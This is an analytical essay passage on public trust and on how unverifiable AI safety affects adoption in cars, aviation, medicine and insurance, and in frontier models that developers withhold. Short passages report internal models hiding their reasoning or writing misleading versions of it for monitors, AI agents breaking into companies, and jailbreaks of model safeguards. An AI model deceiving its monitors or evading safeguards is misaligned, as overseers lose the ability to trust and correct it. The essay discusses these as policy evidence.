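O'Neill objects that polls of this kind ask for one general attitude, while sensible people trust some members of a group and not others. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked about particular tasks. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted humans to review its work. But even detailed polls measure only trust, so they can't show whether the 74% who have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies are right.

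### Whether evidence changes minds about driverless cars

Waymo's cars have a long public record of fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If people based their trust on evidence, their fear of driverless cars should have fallen as that record grew.

The American Automobile Association regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In late 2017, 63% said they would. By April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the figure was 73%. It was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 61% in early 2025. Fear was more common in 2025 than in 2022, although the safety evidence for Waymo's cars had become much stronger.

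This comparison can't show that people ignored the evidence. The question covers every maker's cars, including those with poor safety records or none, and most of the drivers lived where they couldn't take a Waymo. Some may have grown less afraid of Waymo and more afraid of its competitors.

Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reviews the favourable figures and still finds Waymo's robotaxis unnerving. The column mentions reports that the cars had driven past stopped school buses and into crime scenes and floodwater. These failures are a good reason to doubt how the cars handle unusual situations, but a weaker reason to doubt their safety record on ordinary city streets, which already includes any injuries the failures caused there.

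Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that a driver who distrusts automation may keep control even when the automation would drive more safely, while one who trusts it too much endangers other people as well. Someone in San Francisco who drives across town because a Waymo seems too dangerous is probably taking the greater risk of injury. Someone who gets into another company's driverless car because Waymo has a good record is relying on a record that doesn't cover that car.

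### When losing trust is justified

People are justified in losing trust if they learn something that bears on what they were trusting. After AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, people could reasonably have less confidence in developers' ability to isolate their tests, and in agents with broad network access. The break-ins gave them almost no reason to distrust a program that reads X-rays. O'Neill gives an example of misplaced distrust, in which parents wrongly thought the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was more dangerous than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk.

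People can also have good reason to trust a system less when nothing has gone wrong. If a customer discovers that a company based its claim of "no failures" entirely on the agent's own reports, the customer should trust the claim less, even if the agent has never paid a forged bill.

A company that discloses a failure gives people reason to think less of its competence but often more of its honesty. Customers who leave for a competitor that has disclosed nothing may be mistaken, since the competitor may have had no failures or may not have looked for any. If customers always punish disclosure, companies will disclose less.

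People can trust an AI agent too much as well as too little, though companies and governments often talk as if too little trust were the only problem. A business can test its own staff for both errors. It might give an accountant 100 bills that the agent has supposedly approved, ten of them forged. An accountant who passes most of the forgeries trusts the agent too much, and one who holds up thirty genuine bills trusts it too little. An accountant who does both can't tell the agent's good decisions from its bad ones and needs better information about each bill.

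## How unverifiable safety affects the adoption of AI in critical uses

A small business can start using the invoice agent on the day it hears about it. An airline can't put a new autopilot into service like that, because a regulator has to approve it first. If nobody can verify that AI is safe, the most useful systems may therefore never reach the places that need them most. The argument has four steps:

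1. A regulator, insurer or buyer accepts an AI system for a critical use only with evidence that it is safe.
2. For many AI systems, nobody can produce that evidence.
3. The regulator, insurer or buyer therefore delays or refuses.
4. Meanwhile, people go without the benefits.

### Aircraft

Aviation fits the argument best. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airliner software, engineers divide each requirement into smaller ones and link each of those to the code that implements it and to a test. An inspector can trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

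If a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can't divide "recognise a runway in daylight" into smaller requirements and point to the weights that meet each one, because training set the weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. The program does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing a single image runs practically every line, even if the network mistakes a motorway for the runway.

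The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges this problem in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. EASA (2026) wants developers to supply other evidence, such as how they chose and labelled the training data, whether the data represents the conditions of use, and how the system handles unusual inputs. Operators would then monitor the system's performance in service. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), these rules prepare for AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal does not address the higher level of AI systems, which operate with little or no human intervention.

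The US Federal Aviation Administration is also starting with low-risk uses. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. The second kind is harder to assess because it soon differs from the version that was approved.

The more people rely on a system, the more evidence of its safety they need. EASA says that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An airline can therefore use an AI program to draft maintenance instructions if an engineer checks every line. The same program would need far more evidence if mechanics followed its instructions unchecked. No test programme could show that a network flying a plane alone meets the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

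Ordinary flight software can't meet that requirement by testing either. Regulators accept it because its makers followed a strict process and similar software has a good record. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), Littlewood and Strigini write that licensing delays can be hugely expensive when regulators lack confidence in a new product, but that little is known about how much reliability the required techniques add. So part of the obstacle for neural networks is that they are unfamiliar. It is hard to say how many useful systems this has delayed, because companies seldom apply for approval they expect a regulator to refuse.

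### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker usually doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

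The second step of the argument fails here because the FDA asks for evidence that companies can produce. As a result, much of the evidence doctors would want is missing. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, looked for published tests on patient data for 521 authorised devices. They found none for 43% of the devices, and randomised trials for only 22. A device can perform well on old images from the hospital that helped develop it and worse on images from another hospital's scanner.

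Trials can provide better evidence. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, more than 105,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial was feasible because breast cancer is common enough to count, unlike catastrophic airliner failures. But it started in 2021 and its results on cancers that appeared between screenings came out only in 2026, and few AI developers leave a product unchanged for that long.

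The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application, under guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The plan lists the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of an X-ray reader might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of images. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can go ahead without a new application, but it can't lower the threshold after seeing the result.

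It is less clear who will notice if an AI medical device gets worse in use. In September 2025, when more than a thousand of these devices were on the market, the FDA asked the public how to measure their performance in real hospitals, including how to detect a gradual decline.

### Insurance

Hospitals and building contractors often can't work without liability insurance, so insurers can act as a second regulator. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies (summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*). WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

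Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted three exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy, and the other two are narrower. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to use them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August 2026.

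One reason insurers give for not covering language models is that they can't predict what the models will do. The insurer Mosaic covers some software with AI features but declines to insure models like ChatGPT, which one of its executives called "too much of a black box".

Insurers also fear many losses at once. Suppose 10,000 customers of the invoice agent each have a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. The insurer would pay an average of $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $7.5 million in a year. But if a single forged email works on every copy of the agent, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $500 million in the hundredth. The average is the same, but only an insurer with $500 million in reserve could sell the policy. Even verifying the 1% failure rate perfectly would not solve this problem, because the failures could still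 happen all at once.

Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, suggests a commercial motive for the exclusions. In Covington's *Who Is Liable When Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes* (2026), she compares them to insurers' early response to cyber risks and sees an opportunity for insurers to sell more cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh, who opposes broad exclusions, says there have been very few claims over AI so far. This fits the commercial explanation and the others equally well. To an insurer, few claims may mean that the risk is small or that a year of large losses is still to come.

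The exclusions don't seem to stop many companies from using AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, who says that most businesses have no AI policy and that many have lost cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with data on AI risks, so Kenneally benefits from alarm about this. But if the claim is right, the third step of the argument fails, because an exclusion can't deter a company that hasn't noticed it. The risk passes to the company and to the people it harms, who may find that nobody can pay them. New insurers also want to cover what the large ones exclude, including Testudo, a start-up whose head was interviewed by S&P Global.

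### Models that developers hold back

Developers can also withhold a model that the law allows them to release. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from the general public because of safety concerns (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They describe models that are hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop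 training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean anything from a tenth of the staff to most of it. But neither company denied the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

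This is the clearest case of missing evidence delaying a powerful product. The employees worry that a model may be able to deceive its testers, so good test results would not reassure them. But the fourth step holds only partly. Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used one to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems, so the public gets some of the benefits without access to the models. Withholding a model also does not remove the danger. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

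### Two models the US government withdrew

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of the dispute, which was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

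Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had never claimed that the model had no jailbreaks, and suspected that no developer could build a model without any. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

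Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound, because every current model would fail that standard. The government could reasonably have demanded a weaker standard, such as a limit on how much more a jailbreak may help an attacker than other public models already do, but nobody had set such a limit. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless", and nearly 80 security specialists asked the government to lift it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

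The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the authorities. It also trained new filters that block the reported techniques 99.9% of the time, and a federal centre tested them, according to CyberScoop. The 99.9% claim can be checked, but it covers only techniques that were already known. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless monitoring stopped the attack first. The filters also flag harmless programming requests more often, as we would expect from Herley's ratchet.

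The two models were unavailable for less than three weeks, but the uncertainty has lasted longer. At the end of June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. A former government adviser quoted by PYMNTS called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". A presidential order that month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, says the directive imposed licensing anyway, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress also calls the result licensing in practice. The administration has since completed a voluntary framework for such models, but Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unpublished. Developers can't prepare evidence for a standard they aren't allowed to read, so this delay comes from secrecy and would continue even if AI were easy to test.

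### Where nobody has to ask

More than a billion people use AI models whose safety nobody has verified, so a lack of safety evidence does not generally stop adoption.

AI is also adopted in critical work with too little checking, which can cause harm. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of US doctors said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had properly tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) later examined the program's record at one hospital system and found that it had missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients.

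Checking safety claims delays adoption where someone can block a product before its first use and expects to be blamed if it fails, as with an airliner. It has little effect where customers can sign up with a credit card and start using the product. Littlewood and Strigini described the same divide in 2000, between safety-critical software, which was subject to strict procedures, and office software, whose makers gave reliability very low priority and whose users had come to accept the faults.

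The strictness of safety checks on AI doesn't always match the risk. Whether a program counts as a medical device in the United States depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company needs authorisation to sell an app for recognising skin cancer, but usually not to offer a general chatbot that gives its opinion on a photograph of a mole. When an FDA committee met in November 2025 to discuss AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any device that used generative AI for treatment, but people were already telling chatbots about their depression. Strict checks on specialised products can therefore push patients towards unchecked chatbots, in which case unverifiable safety affects which AI people use more than how much they use it.

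### The cost of waiting

Where regulators do make people wait, the delay can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how fast the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. In the short term, the early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every one, and in many cases over half a million more.

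A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. If human drivers would otherwise cause 40,000 deaths a year, roughly the recent American figure, driverless cars would save this many lives a year:

| Safety of the cars | They do 10% of the driving | They do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safer than human drivers | 400 | 4,000 |
| 90% safer | 3,600 | 36,000 |

Self-driving cars that stayed only 10% safer than human drivers would need 50 years to save 200,000 people, even if they did all the driving. Most of the benefit of an early release comes later, from cars that are much safer and more common because they were released sooner. If early release doesn't speed up improvement or adoption, most of that benefit disappears.

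A more serious difficulty is that nobody could apply the 10% rule before release. A fleet would have to drive about 55 billion miles to distinguish a 10% reduction in deaths reliably from luck, some 200 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A regulator who thinks a car is 10% safer may be approving one that is 10% more dangerous. But by waiting, the same regulator could be holding back a car that is 50% safer, so the uncertainty doesn't justify delay. It favours a small release that can grow as injuries and crashes provide evidence.

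In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman argues that fewer total deaths don't make self-driving cars acceptable if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. If the cars saved ten passengers but killed five more pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but the pedestrians would not have agreed to the added risk.

### The cost of a failure that discredits a technology

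An early release can also backfire. Suppose that mature driverless cars would save 20,000 lives a year and that an early release brings them forward by five years, which saves 100,000 lives. If a scandal then sets the technology back by ten years, the delay leads to 200,000 deaths, a net loss of 100,000 lives. The early release still saves lives on average if the probability of such a scandal is below 50%.

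In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian. The accident might have been a scandal of this kind. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits. Officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not told them at first about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion.

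But Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and American drivers became less afraid of self-driving cars between 2023 and early 2025. So the accident ruined Cruise without setting back self-driving cars in general. California's complaint was partly about Cruise's honesty, which was no reason to punish a competitor. If Cruise had described the whole accident on the first day, it might have kept its permits too.

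Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that accidents set back. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on people's health, but American regulators approved no new reactor construction for over thirty years. Rising costs were also a cause, and had led power companies to cancel reactors even before the accident. After the much worse accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died from cold as a result than from the accident itself.

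Weinberg, the physicist who coined "trans-scientific", ran a nuclear laboratory and saw how the technology changed under public scrutiny. In *Scientists and Education*, Dixon recalls a talk where Weinberg described an "escalation of contingency", in which each unlikely accident seemed more plausible once people had discussed it in public, so engineers added more and more safety systems until these dominated the design. Weinberg did not blame the public for this and made a point of praising open debate.

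Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* suggests that, since science can't predict the exact probability of a serious reactor accident, engineers could design reactors whose safety depends on laws of nature instead of pumps and valves that may fail. Swedish and German designers had proposed such reactors in 1983, and Weinberg thought serious accidents in them would be perhaps a thousand times less likely. In 2023 engineers at Shidao Bay in China tested two reactors descended from the German idea by cutting the power to their cooling systems while they were running. The same test could have caused a meltdown in an ordinary reactor, but both reactors cooled down by themselves.

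Some uses of AI allow a similar design. If the invoice agent can draw only on an account that holds $5,000, no forger can take more than that, whatever the model does, and a bank can confirm the limit without understanding the model. Such a limit is much harder to find for the models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, because people want those models to do research, write software and run other programs, and each of these tasks requires access that a limit would take away.
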